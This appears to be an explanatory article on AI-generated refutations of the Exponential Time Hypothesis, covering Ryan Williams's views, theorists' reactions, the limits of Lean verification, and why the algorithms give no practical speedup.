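ETH requires particular care in defining a computing step. If a program could add, multiply and divide whole numbers of any length in a single step, it could square a number repeatedly until it had exponentially many digits. It could then do an exponential amount of work on that number in one operation. Theorists have known since the 1970s that such a program could solve 3-SAT in a polynomial number of steps. A Lean proof based on that definition could be free of errors and still have no bearing on ETH, which is about machines that handle a limited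 amount of information at each step. This is only an illustration, and Impagliazzo may have meant something else.

The three had agreed to study OpenAI's proof, and on 1 November Voss described them as reviewing OpenAI's results. Anthropic had a separate proof, so ETH would have remained refuted even if OpenAI's paper contained a mistake. The three could still help the field understand why OpenAI's method works and whether anyone can take it further.

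News outlets continued to present the result as awaiting their judgement. On 7 November the news site ShiftDelete.Net ran the headline *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). By then, theorists could learn why ETH is false from Kintali's and O'Donnell's simplified proofs.

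## Why had Ryan Williams doubted the hypothesis, and was he vindicated?

Ryan Williams, the third examiner, had said in public for more than a decade that he thought SETH was false. In his published estimates, he gave SETH a 25% chance of being true and ETH 70%. The refutation therefore vindicated his doubts about SETH, but it also disproved ETH, which he had thought was probably true.

Williams stated his doubt most plainly on a slide from about 2014, in *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*. He wrote "I believe SETH is false", admitted that this was the minority opinion, and joked that there was no chance of anyone proving him wrong in his lifetime. Proving him wrong would have required proving SETH, and with it P ≠ NP, which nobody knows how to do. He was not predicting that anyone would refute SETH.

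### Why he disbelieved SETH

Before the refutation, Williams told Peterman in an interview in *MIT Complexity Theorist* that his doubts began when he was a student, before SETH had a name. Other NP-complete problems had algorithms that clearly beat exhaustive search, and he saw no reason why satisfiability should be special.

One of his examples is Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. There are 2^n subsets, but one can split the numbers in half, list the 2^(n/2) possible sums of each half, sort the lists, and look for a pair of sums, one from each list, that adds up to the target. This takes about 2^(n/2) time.

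The comparison gives some reason to doubt SETH but not ETH, because 2^(n/2) is still exponential. Even against SETH it is only an analogy, because the shortcuts of this kind that many NP-complete problems have each depend on the structure of the problem.

Williams's other reason was practical. He told Peterman that "the truth value of SETH to me is almost irrelevant", because he got good ideas by assuming it was false. Because his disbelief was partly a working method, his estimate of 25% is a better guide to what he thought was true.

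The people who proposed the hypotheses were not dogmatic about them either. Williams recalled Impagliazzo telling him that they had deliberately avoided the word "conjecture". They wanted a lower bound that was more controversial than P ≠ NP and would make people think. The undated abstract for *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, an Institute for Advanced Study talk by one of Paturi's collaborators, says there was "no consensus" on whether ETH and SETH were true.

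### Ten years of failed attacks

The 2014 slides are mostly a history of Williams's attempts to refute SETH, and he marked each one "FAILED".

In the summer of 2003, Williams tried to turn satisfiability into a search for triangles in a network. He would split the n variables into three groups and make a node for each of the 2^(n/3) settings of each group. He would then join two nodes from different groups if their settings didn't violate any clause, so that a triangle would give a setting of all the variables. Fast matrix multiplication can find a triangle among N nodes in about N^2.4 steps, which here is 2^(0.8n), or 1.74^n. The plan failed because a clause can have variables in all three groups, while an edge involves only two.

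That autumn he saw that edges are enough if each constraint involves only two variables. This gave him a faster algorithm for Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two sides so that as many edges as possible run between them. The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger had listed finding such an algorithm as an open problem in a survey.

From 2005 to 2007 Williams looked for problems with polynomial-time algorithms where any real speed-up would refute SETH. One was k-Dominating Set, which asks for k nodes in a graph such that every other node is next to at least one of them. To encode a formula, he split its variables into k parts and made a node for each of the 2^(n/k) settings of each part. He also made a node for each clause and joined it to every setting that satisfies it. A dominating set of k nodes then corresponds to a satisfying setting of the whole formula. The known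 algorithm takes about N^k steps on N nodes. An algorithm that took N^(k−e) steps would solve satisfiability in about 2^((1−e/k)n) steps, but he couldn't find one. Others could read the reduction as a conditional lower bound, a sign that the known algorithm was the best possible.

In 2010 Williams rewrote formulas as polynomials and tried to evaluate them quickly with the fast Fourier transform. For ordinary formulas this worked much worse than existing algorithms. But it also worked on a far more general class of circuits called ACC, which have a fixed number of layers and may include gates that test whether the sum of their inputs is divisible by a fixed number. A day after he had the algorithm, he used it to solve a notorious open problem by proving that polynomial-size ACC circuits can't solve every problem in NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP.

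He tried again in 2013 through the orthogonal vectors problem, combining polynomials with fast matrix multiplication. This later gave him a satisfiability algorithm that only matched the best one known. The same idea, applied to finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, beat the n^3 method by more than any fixed power of log n. Whether that was possible had been an open question for 40 years.

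These results show why disbelieving SETH was useful to Williams, but they are not evidence that SETH was false. If anything, the fact that someone so motivated and inventive had failed for a decade to refute it was evidence in its favour.

### The Merlin–Arthur result

His strongest evidence against the thinking behind SETH came two years after the slides, when *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur* (Williams, 2016) refuted two stronger hypotheses that Impagliazzo and others had proposed. Both concern proofs that Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, sends to Arthur, who has limited time but may toss coins to check them. According to the Merlin–Arthur version, there is no single e above 0 for which, for every k, Arthur can use Merlin's help to confirm in time 2^((1−e)n) that a k-SAT formula has no satisfying setting.

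Williams showed that Arthur can do it in about 2^(n/2) time, for every k. The protocol splits the variables into two halves. Each of the 2^(n/2) settings of the first half has a count, which is the number of settings of the second half that complete it to a satisfying assignment. Merlin sends Arthur a polynomial Q in one variable whose values at 1, 2, 3 and so on are supposed to be these counts. The degree of Q is 2^(n/2), up to a polynomial factor.

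Arthur picks a random point r and computes for himself what Q(r) should be. This takes about 2^(n/2) steps, because he adds one term for each setting of the second half. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if Arthur chooses r from a much larger range, a false polynomial will almost certainly give the wrong value. If Q passes this check, he computes its values at all the required points and adds them up, again in about 2^(n/2) steps. The sum is the number of settings that satisfy the formula.

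At n = 100, Arthur needs about 10^15 steps, while exhaustive search would need 10^30. A believer in SETH could no longer say that checking that no solution exists requires trying nearly all the settings.

The result didn't refute SETH, because Arthur can't produce Q without Merlin. It also didn't refute NSETH, the version in which Arthur gets a proof but can't toss coins. Choosing r takes at least n/2 coin tosses. If Arthur tried every possible outcome instead, he would repeat a check of 2^(n/2) steps at least 2^(n/2) times, for a total of at least 2^n steps.

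For ETH the protocol changed nothing, since 2^(n/2) is exponential.

### His probabilities

Williams estimated the likelihood of several conjectures in an essay, "Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity", which was circulating by early 2018. According to the blog post *predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019), it came out in October 2019 in a Springer anniversary volume. Seto reproduces the essay's table of estimates in *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*. Williams gave 80% to P ≠ NP, 70% to ETH, 25% to SETH and 15% to NSETH. He warned that the values were not rigorous and that their relative sizes mattered more than the values themselves.

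Since SETH implies ETH, and ETH implies P ≠ NP, simple subtraction turns his numbers into probabilities for four separate possibilities:

| Possibility | Probability implied by Williams's figures |
|---|---|
| SETH is true, and so are ETH and P ≠ NP | 25% |
| ETH is true but SETH is false | 45% |
| P ≠ NP, but ETH is false | 10% |
| P = NP | 20% |

Williams thought it most likely that ETH was true and SETH was false. Two thirds of his doubt about ETH came from the possibility that P = NP. He gave only a 10% chance that 3-SAT is hard but not exponentially hard, the least likely possibility by his estimates. Most theorists now think this is the case, since they believe that P ≠ NP.

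The refutation is a particular algorithm that is barely faster than exponential, and such an algorithm could easily exist even if P ≠ NP. It would therefore be a mistake to read the same figures literally. They would now make P = NP twice as likely as not, because it accounts for 20 of the 30 percentage points Williams gave to ETH being false.

In *NP is Hard*, a 2018 post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow called Williams's 20% chance of P = NP "nearly 20% too high". The post was mainly a reply to Emanuele Viola, a theorist who had said he believed P = NP. Since P = NP would make ETH false, Viola's position implied more doubt about ETH than Williams had. Viola argued that the field had been surprised before, and that it had proved fewer important lower bounds than upper bounds. Fortnow wrote that Williams's 20% rested on similar logic. Richard Lipton had also argued from past surprises,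 although a comment under the post reports that he had since changed his mind.

Fortnow answered that people who argue this way pick out the few surprises and ignore all the theorems that came out as expected. He added that complexity theory had seen no surprise on that scale since the early 1990s. Later breakthroughs had surprising proofs, he said, but the theorems themselves "surprised no one". The refutation of ETH is an exception, and it makes the argument from past surprises look stronger than it did in 2018, though it doesn't show that Viola is right about P = NP.

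### Why most theorists believed ETH

Bill Gasarch, who writes Computational Complexity with Fortnow, had written down the majority's reasons about two years before the refutation but hadn't published them. He posted the note there unchanged on 1 November 2026, in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), remarking that it was dated, "but that's the point".

The note starts with P ≠ NP, which Gasarch gives two reasons to believe besides his own opinion. The first is that many people have tried and failed to find a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem. The second, which he finds more persuasive, is that satisfiability is NP-complete, as Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved in the early 1970s. For ETH, he has the failures and his opinion, but no theorem like Cook and Levin's. He wishes there were one but doubts that it is possible.

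He reasoned in the same way about two other assumptions. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, which has an n^2 algorithm. The other concerned all-pairs shortest paths, a route-finding problem on which Williams had made progress, which has an n^3 algorithm. Theorists widely believed that nobody could lower either exponent. By the time Gasarch posted the note, Anthropic had algorithms that ran in n^1.9992 time for 3SUM and n^2.9995 time for shortest paths with whole-number lengths. All three beliefs had rested on a history of failed attempts, and all three were wrong. Gasarch counted four favourite assumptions, of which only the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, had turned out to be true.

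Decades of failure were decent evidence that no large, easily found improvement existed, and the new results are consistent with that. The exponent for 3SUM fell by 0.0008, and the new 3-SAT algorithms guarantee a gain only on formulas too large for any computer to store. But each of the three hypotheses also ruled out tiny improvements, and failing to find a large improvement is only weak evidence against tiny ones.

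The failures were also less independent than they looked. As clauses got longer, branching, local search and the polynomial method all slowed down in the same way, and Williams's 2013 attack only matched a bound that was already known. The barrier turned out to apply only to those methods, although it had been natural to think it was more general.

The large number of papers that assumed ETH also does not show how hard people had tried to refute it, because deriving a lower bound from ETH does not involve looking for a faster 3-SAT algorithm. Williams told Peterman that belief in SETH made for "a convenient worldview", because it implied that many textbook algorithms were already optimal.

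Gasarch was right to worry about the missing theorem. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane had provided a partial substitute by showing that either 3-SAT, graph colouring and several other problems all have subexponential algorithms or none of them do. But their result doesn't cover most of NP, because the usual reductions to 3-SAT add too many variables. Less would change if ETH was false than if P = NP, so there was less reason to think ETH had to be true. Williams hardly allowed for this difference, since he put the probability of ETH only ten percentage points below that of P ≠ NP.

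### How well his views held up

Williams was right about SETH when most of his colleagues were wrong. He was also right about NSETH, because a fast algorithm for k-SAT can recognize unsatisfiable formulas without being given a proof.

Williams gave ETH a 70% chance of being true, and it was false, but one failed 70% estimate doesn't show that someone judges badly. A common way to score such estimates is to square the distance between each probability and the outcome, so that lower is better. Williams scores 0.49 on ETH, 0.06 on SETH and 0.02 on NSETH, or about 0.57 in total. Saying 50% each time would have scored 0.75, and saying 90% each time would have scored 2.43. Williams therefore did better than a confident believer would have, though the test is crude because a single algorithm settled all three questions.

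He also didn't predict when this would happen. Fortnow made a loose prediction in 2016, when he wrote on Computational Complexity that nobody was likely to disprove SETH in the near future. The disproof came ten years later, and his prediction was too vague about timing to say whether he was wrong.

Williams did better on the kind of mathematics involved. Anthropic's algorithm looks much like his 2003 plan. He split the variables into three groups and got stuck on clauses with variables in all three. Anthropic's algorithm instead splits the clauses into batches and copies variables until none belongs to more than two batches. Each table then acts as an edge, and with three batches the sum to compute is a weighted count of triangles, which matrix multiplication speeds up. Williams's slides contain nothing like the signed sums, which supply the further gain. The overall strategy is the one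 he had pursued with dominating sets, which was to turn satisfiability into a huge instance of a problem with a polynomial-time algorithm and then find a slightly better algorithm for that problem.

OpenAI's interpolation method is closer to Williams's work with polynomials. Both the method and the Merlin–Arthur protocol encode the number of satisfying settings in a one-variable polynomial. Arthur needs Merlin to supply the polynomial, whereas OpenAI's algorithm computes it unaided. These similarities are mathematical and don't show that either model drew on his papers.

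However, the attacks in his slides all targeted SETH. If the triangle plan had worked, it would have solved satisfiability in time 1.74^n for clauses of every length. That would have refuted SETH in 2003, but not ETH.

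## How convinced were other theorists, and by what?

Most theorists who gave a verdict in the first weeks accepted that ETH was false, although few reported checking a proof. Lance Fortnow was the most direct. On 28 October, two days after the announcements, he wrote on Computational Complexity that he had not verified the proof, but that it was safe to assume ETH was "toast". He didn't give his reasons, but his post links to OpenAI's Lean proof, Anthropic's separate paper and the simpler write-ups by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, which together make a strong case even for someone who hasn't worked through any of them.

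Holger Dell of the IT University of Copenhagen, who was not involved in the work, told *Science*, "Clearly this is a major breakthrough." Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) repeats the remark but doesn't mention whether Dell had checked anything. The most enthusiastic comment came from Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, one of the companies involved. He called the result the biggest surprise he had seen in 20 years, according to 凤凰网's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026). Bubeck may well have meant it, but an employee's praise doesn't show what outside theorists thought.

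Stefan Szeider of TU Wien was more reserved. In a note of 27 October, he declined to judge whether the proof was correct and wrote "if the result holds" when discussing its consequences.

Several other theorists wrote as if the refutation were correct. Bill Gasarch published his old reasons for believing ETH as a record of a mistake, and Brunner, Demaine and their colleagues put "ETH is Dead" in the title of a paper. In late November, in the opening sentence that Cook quotes, the cryptographers Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass described their own proof as an alternative one "for the refutation of ETH". They left out the word "claimed", which Szeider and the three examiners had used a month before.

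On 28 November, Novaknown still reported that no person had confirmed either company's proof. That was fair to say of the two original papers, since the examiners had not given a verdict. But a theorist could also become convinced that the theorem is true by reading one of the simpler proofs or relying on Lean.

### What Lean can and cannot settle

Lean guarantees the theorem written in the file, but a reader still has to judge whether that theorem is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version that looks right is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean still accepts the statement as grammatical.

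Nobody could finish a proof of that statement, so the mistake would be discovered. Xena applies the same reasoning to a much larger case, the classification of finite simple groups. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that no one is known to have checked carefully, and the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the company Axiom has a proof.

This is less reassuring for ETH, because the theorem that refutes it says that a fast algorithm exists, and a careless definition can make such a theorem easier to prove. Suppose someone measured running time against L, the number of bits it takes to write the formula down, and proved that 3-SAT has an algorithm that runs in time 2^(o(L)). Exhaustive search already achieves this. Each of the n variables must appear at least once, and its name takes about log n bits. With a million variables, a name takes 20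 bits and L is at least 20 million, so the number of settings, 2^n, is at most 2^(L/20). The 20 grows with n, which makes the exponent o(L). Lean would accept a correct proof of this theorem, even though it has no bearing on ETH.

OpenAI's formal statement doesn't have this flaw. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) summarizes the notes that accompany the file. The theorem is about counting the satisfying assignments of formulas with a fixed maximum clause length. The exponent in the running time depends on n, the number of variables, as it should, and the input length contributes only a polynomial factor. The theorem also limits memory to a polynomial amount.

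### Why the weaker bound is enough

The running time in OpenAI's Lean file is slightly worse than the one in its paper. Apart from polynomial factors, it is

2^(O(n (log log n)^2 / √(log n)))

while the paper has log log n without the square. This is the same exponent that the interpolation method with parity checks reaches, and the better one comes from the algorithm in the paper's appendix. The Lean proof may therefore follow an earlier version of the argument.

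As before, u stands for log n. The exponent divided by n is a constant times log u / √u in the paper and a constant times (log u)^2 / √u in the Lean file. The table shows both without the constants and uses natural logarithms.

| u = log n | Paper: log u / √u | Lean file: (log u)^2 / √u |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.014 | 0.19 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0018 | 0.034 |

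The second column takes longer to shrink, but it also goes to zero, because √u outgrows every fixed power of log u. The Lean bound is therefore also subexponential, which is enough to refute ETH. Even (log log n)^10 would have been enough. A bound of 2^(n/1000) would not refute ETH, although it would be a far better guarantee for any formula that fits in a computer.

The difference doesn't affect whether ETH is true, but it matters to anyone who wants to cite the sharper running time, which is supported only by the paper.

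### Who compared the files with the theorem?

The day after the announcement, Szeider, a theorist outside OpenAI, compared the company's formal statement with the intended theorem and found that it stated the result correctly, with the weaker bound. This finding is narrow, but Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem. A month later, Novaknown overlooked his comparison in a table of who had checked what, listing nobody as having compared OpenAI's statement with its paper.

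Anthropic's Lean file covers the main theorem of its paper, with the same bound. But the company was open about how little human checking it had done. AI models wrote the Lean proof, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and AI models also compared it with the printed proof. Copies of one model may share a misunderstanding, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a separate reader's. Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that people could check it, but noted in an appendix that no person was known to have done so.

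Totó Busnello, a volunteer, then read both companies' formal statements by hand. He reported this on the examination's discussion site and added that he had not compared the statements with the papers. Without that comparison, a reading can catch a strange definition or a missing condition, but it can't show that the formal theorem matches the printed one.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem in the Lean file | Main result with a slightly weaker bound | Main theorem of the paper |
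| People who read the formal statement | Szeider, Busnello | Busnello |
| Who compared it with the intended theorem | Szeider | AI models |

Mismatches between Lean files and papers are common enough to make these comparisons worthwhile. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers on 6 October, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena found that in around 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the accompanying Lean theorem is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the Lean code covered more than that, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

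Lean itself can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean disproof, made with AI help, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It exploited a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that does the final checking. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they had a fix an hour after someone reported the bug. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another bug, which let through a very short bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The developers have also fixed this bug, which affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

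A bug of this kind is unlikely to explain the ETH proofs. It would have to account for two files from different companies, and for people being able to write out the argument in ordinary mathematics afterwards.

### From Turing machines to ordinary computers

Carlos Toledo, who was independently replicating the Lean checks, pointed out another gap on 26 October. Both Lean files count the steps of a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, moving along it one cell at a time. The papers give running times for a model closer to an ordinary computer, which can fetch any item in its memory directly. Neither company had formalized the conversion between the two models.

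Refuting ETH for Turing machines also refutes it for ordinary computers, because an ordinary computer can imitate a Turing machine with little extra work. Imitation in the other direction is slower, since a Turing machine has to move along its tape to reach its data. But even if this squares the running time, it only doubles the exponent, so an exponent that was a vanishing fraction of n remains one. A Turing machine also can't multiply enormous numbers in a single step, so the files avoid a loophole that would make 3-SAT artificially easy.

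On 6 November Toledo reported computer checks that closed the gap for both companies' proofs, along with a checked running time for the ordinary-computer model. Novaknown lists the limits Toledo disclosed. Agents running on Claude, the model behind Anthropic's proof, wrote the connecting argument, and another agent approved part of the work. The checks used modified copies of the companies' files, and some connecting steps were still in prose. Toledo also noted that a person still has to judge whether the files define ETH as textbooks do, and called this "a reading, not a theorem"; more Lean code would not remove the need for that judgment.

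In *Complexity and Lean*, a post on Computational Complexity from 15 October 2026, Fortnow had explained why such steps take so much work. His example was a classic theorem about randomized algorithms whose proof comes down to one formula. Claude could formalize the probability argument without much trouble, but Lean required some care that people skip on paper, because the argument needs n^k / 2^n to be less than 1. With k = 3, that is true at n = 10, where the ratio is 1000/1024, but false at n = 9, where it is 729/512, so short inputs need separate treatment.

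The hard part to formalize was showing that a formula in the proof can be computed in polynomial time, which Fortnow had not even mentioned in his first write-up. The formula combines strings of bits with XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree, and then takes an OR of the results. A computer can clearly do this in polynomial time, but proving it in Lean requires describing the computation using a Turing machine or an equivalent definition. Fortnow tried an equivalent definition that builds functions up from a few simple ones. XOR alone needed four helper functions, because the definition allows recursion only over the bits of one number, and XOR has to go through two numbers together.

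A refutation of ETH is a claim about running time, so its formal statement has to describe machines, steps and encoded inputs. That gives a human reader much more to check than Fermat's Last Theorem, which can be stated formally in two lines. Before publishing his post, Fortnow added that OpenAI had released a Lean proof of another result about complexity classes, and suggested that readers might ignore the whole post.

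### Why theorists still wanted a proof they could read

Five days before the ETH announcements, Fortnow described what it is like to check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he recalled that when he started graduate school in 1985, his adviser, Michael Sipser, gave him a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad. It contained an early proof of the switching lemma, a tool for showing what certain simple circuits can't compute. Fortnow spent many hours on it until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow wrote that he "had nothing".

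He had done by hand roughly what Lean does. He only really understood the lemma years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof, building on one by Alexander Razborov. He gave up on fully understanding the original proofs of some other famous results, even after hearing their authors explain them. He trusted the authors and the people he hoped had read the papers. His verdict on ETH was therefore not much of a departure, since theorists had long accepted theorems they had not checked, and Lean gave them a better reason to do so.

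In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), a 13 November post about OpenAI's earlier release of 722 papers, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman wrote that he believes results that Lean has verified but considers this "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. By that standard, Fortnow only believed on 28 October that ETH was false. Working through O'Donnell's exposition could let someone know it.

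A Lean proof also need not follow the argument in the paper it accompanies. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's paper on the equations of fluid flow differs from its Lean proof. They distinguish two tasks that people often confuse. An AI model may find any Lean proof of a correct formal statement, or it may translate the whole written argument faithfully. Success at the first doesn't show that the written proof is right, since the model may have changed the argument to get it through Lean.

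The first task is enough to show that ETH is false, but a theorist who wants to improve the algorithm also needs the written argument. Dias and Lima had to study how one of OpenAI's methods balances the computation required by its different parts to work out where the method reaches its limit. Majdoddin needed the structure of Anthropic's algorithm to find its limit.

That understanding can be hard to get. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released on 6 October, also came with a Lean certificate, but Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for much of her career, found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. In messages that Aaronson (2026) published the next day in *The Mathocalypse*, she complained of irrelevant citations and a strange new code at the centre of the proof, and still thought there might be a more natural one. The ETH refutation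 was easier to understand. OpenAI had its paper rewritten before releasing it, and theorists had two simpler versions within two days.

### The comparison with Babai's proof

In arguing for caution about ETH, Novaknown points to László Babai's algorithm for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their nodes. It is the best-known recent case of an error in a celebrated complexity result. Babai announced the algorithm in 2015, with a running time only a little above polynomial. Fourteen months later, Harald Helfgott found a serious error in the running-time analysis, which meant the algorithm was slower than Babai had claimed. Babai repaired the algorithm within days, and his original claim survived.

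Babai's proof is relevant because the refutation of ETH also depends on a running time, and it had been public for more than a year before anyone noticed that the running time Babai claimed was wrong. An expert's confidence in a long paper that few people have read closely is weak evidence that the paper is correct. In his post on messy proofs, Fortnow names Babai's as one he would rather not get started on.

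But nobody had checked Babai's proof by computer. Helfgott found a step that didn't follow, which is the kind of mistake Lean rejects. A comparable error in OpenAI's paper could invalidate the sharper exponent, which its Lean file doesn't cover, but not the refutation. For ETH to stand, the error would have to be in the formal statement or in Lean itself, and it would have to affect Anthropic's separate proof as well. The formal statement is also much shorter than a sixty-page argument, and Szeider had read OpenAI's statement within a day.

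## Does the refutation make hard problems easier, or bring P versus NP closer?

The refutation has no practical use so far, because neither company's algorithm guarantees a gain on any formula small enough to write down. It gives nothing new for many other NP problems, and it leaves P versus NP open. Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin now expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long, but he was reacting to other AI results that came out a month after the refutation.

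### How large a formula has to be

On 27 October Szeider calculated how large a formula must be before OpenAI's algorithms do anything other than try every setting of the variables. These sizes aren't in OpenAI's paper, but they follow from its parameters. The interpolation algorithm in the main text tries every setting for any formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables, a number with about three billion digits. The algorithm in the appendix does the same for any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

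In the step behind the second figure, as Dias and Lima describe it, the algorithm takes the base-2 logarithm of the total number of variables and clauses, rounds it up, divides it by 131,072 (2^17) and rounds down. The result sets how many levels of detail the first round of the calculation keeps. If the logarithm is 131,071 or less, the result is 0, the method can't start, and the algorithm tries every setting instead. This doesn't affect a refutation of ETH, because ETH only concerns what happens as n grows without limit.

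Even without this rule, the gain would start only at large n. The exponent in OpenAI's main theorem is n log log n / √(log n), up to a constant factor. This table is calculated with that constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2. Exhaustive search has exponent n, so the last column shows what fraction of that exponent remains.

| n | log n | log log n | log log n / √(log n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^16 = 65,536 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
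| 2^64 | 64 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2^256 | 256 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 2^65536 | 65,536 | 16 | 0.0625 |

At 65,536 variables there is no gain, and for somewhat smaller n the fraction is slightly above 1. PPSZ, the best older method for 3-SAT, has exponent 0.386n. The new algorithm would overtake it only at about 2^560 variables, which is more than 10^168, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms.

The real constant is much larger than 1. With a constant C, the algorithm beats exhaustive search only when √(log n) is greater than C log log n. Doubling C more than quadruples log n at the crossover, and so also the number of digits in n. Dias and Lima put the crossover at about 10^32 variables for C = 2, 10^126 for C = 3 and 10^3517 for C = 10. Their figures don't match the table exactly because they use natural logarithms, as OpenAI's paper does, and changing the base changes the constant.

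They then traced the constants through the appendix. One of their cases is 3-SAT with 4.26 clauses per variable, roughly where random formulas are hardest, and with every variable occurring at least three times. The network of tables has about 45 connections per variable, and each connection adds at least 16,077 / √(log n) to the exponent, where logarithms are to base 2. The exponent is therefore at least 725,000 n / √(log n). For this to be less than n, log n must exceed 5 × 10^11, so n must have more than 150 billion digits.

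Part of such a constant often comes from generous rounding in the proof. Dias and Lima checked this on small cases by counting exactly the combinations the algorithm goes through. The exponent of the exact count was only 10 to 13% below the estimate, so more careful counting would not bring the crossover near a usable size.

Voss reported a threshold of 10^10000 variables for Anthropic's algorithm. According to Majdoddin, Anthropic's paper instead states that the bound in terms of the number of clauses m beats exhaustive search only when log m is above 8000. Majdoddin's own figure of 2^33858, or about 10^10192, is closer to Voss's, but it is a number of clauses and applies only to formulas with as many clauses as variables. At 4.26 clauses per variable, it rises to 2^552040. For 3-SAT formulas with any number of clauses, Majdoddin estimates that the algorithm overtakes the best older ones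 at 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables.

Majdoddin also improved the algorithm. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the crossover fell from 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420, which is still more than the number of atoms in the universe. For general 3-SAT, the estimated crossover fell to 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables.

These numbers are so high because the exponent falls very slowly as the algorithm divides the formula into more batches. To beat the best older algorithms on general 3-SAT, the exponent per shared variable has to drop to the order of 1/10,000. If it falls like 1/√(log K), where K is the number of batches, log K has to be about 10^8. Even at 1/log K, Majdoddin's limit for algorithms that arrange the batches in a grid, K would have to be about 2^10000. A more exact version of this argument shows that no grid algorithm can beat the older ones on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than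 about 2^6000 variables. An exponent that fell like 1/√K would reach the target with only 10^8 batches, but no known construction has an exponent that falls like a power of K.

### Why practical solvers have nothing to fear

Most practical SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which turns each failed attempt into a new clause. Suppose a formula with 100 variables contains these three clauses:

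(not-a OR b) AND (not-a OR not-c OR d) AND (not-b OR not-c OR not-d)

The solver first tries a = true, and the first clause then forces b to be true. It then tries a value for an unrelated variable e, followed by c = true. Now the second clause requires d to be true and the third requires it to be false, so this attempt fails.

A simple search would go back one step and try c = false. A CDCL solver first works out what caused the conflict. Here e was not involved, and b was true only because a was, so the cause was that a and c were both true. The solver adds the clause (not-a OR not-c) to the formula, returns to the point where it had set only a and b, and sets c to false. The new clause rules out a quarter of all settings, or 2^98 of them, after a single failure. Formulas that come from checking a chip design or making a timetable often yield many short clauses like this.

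CDCL has no good worst-case guarantee. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, on random 3-SAT formulas with many clauses per variable, the kind of reasoning CDCL uses almost always needs exponentially many steps to show that no solution exists. The new algorithms are therefore faster than CDCL on these formulas when n is large enough.

That limit is irrelevant in practice. On 4 November, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow responded to people discussing whether some version of the refutation algorithm could help solve real SAT problems. He wrote, "It will never beat CDCL." He gave no argument, and no theorem covers every algorithm that someone might build on the same ideas. But Majdoddin's limit rules out one large family of them at any usable size, so Fortnow's prediction looks safe.

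Szeider, who works on practical solving, responded within a day with a note giving the thresholds above. He co-wrote *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (2023), a survey of how SAT solvers developed. Like Fortnow, he told users of solvers that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

Dias and Lima measured how slow exhaustive search is, even on tiny formulas. They counted the satisfying settings of 100 standard test formulas, each with 20 variables and 91 clauses. Exhaustive search took 0.78 seconds on average, while variable elimination, a textbook method that removes one variable at a time, took 0.004 seconds. With 50 variables, exhaustive search would have to check 2^50 settings, but existing counting programs routinely handle formulas of that size.

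### Problems that gain nothing even in theory

The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't speed up every problem in NP, even though they all reduce to 3-SAT. Fortnow explained why on Computational Complexity on 28 October, using the examples of Subset Sum and the Traveling Salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through n cities. The fastest known methods take about 2^(n/2) steps for Subset Sum and about 2^n for Traveling Salesman. The new algorithm improves neither, because translating these problems into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

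In Subset Sum, n variables are enough to record which of the n numbers are in the subset. Checking the total takes more variables, because the formula has to carry out the addition with short clauses, usually with a variable for every bit of every running total. If the numbers are short, this doesn't take many variables, but Subset Sum is already easy in that case, because one can list all the totals that occur. In the hard cases, the length of each number is proportional to n, so the formula has about n^2 variables.

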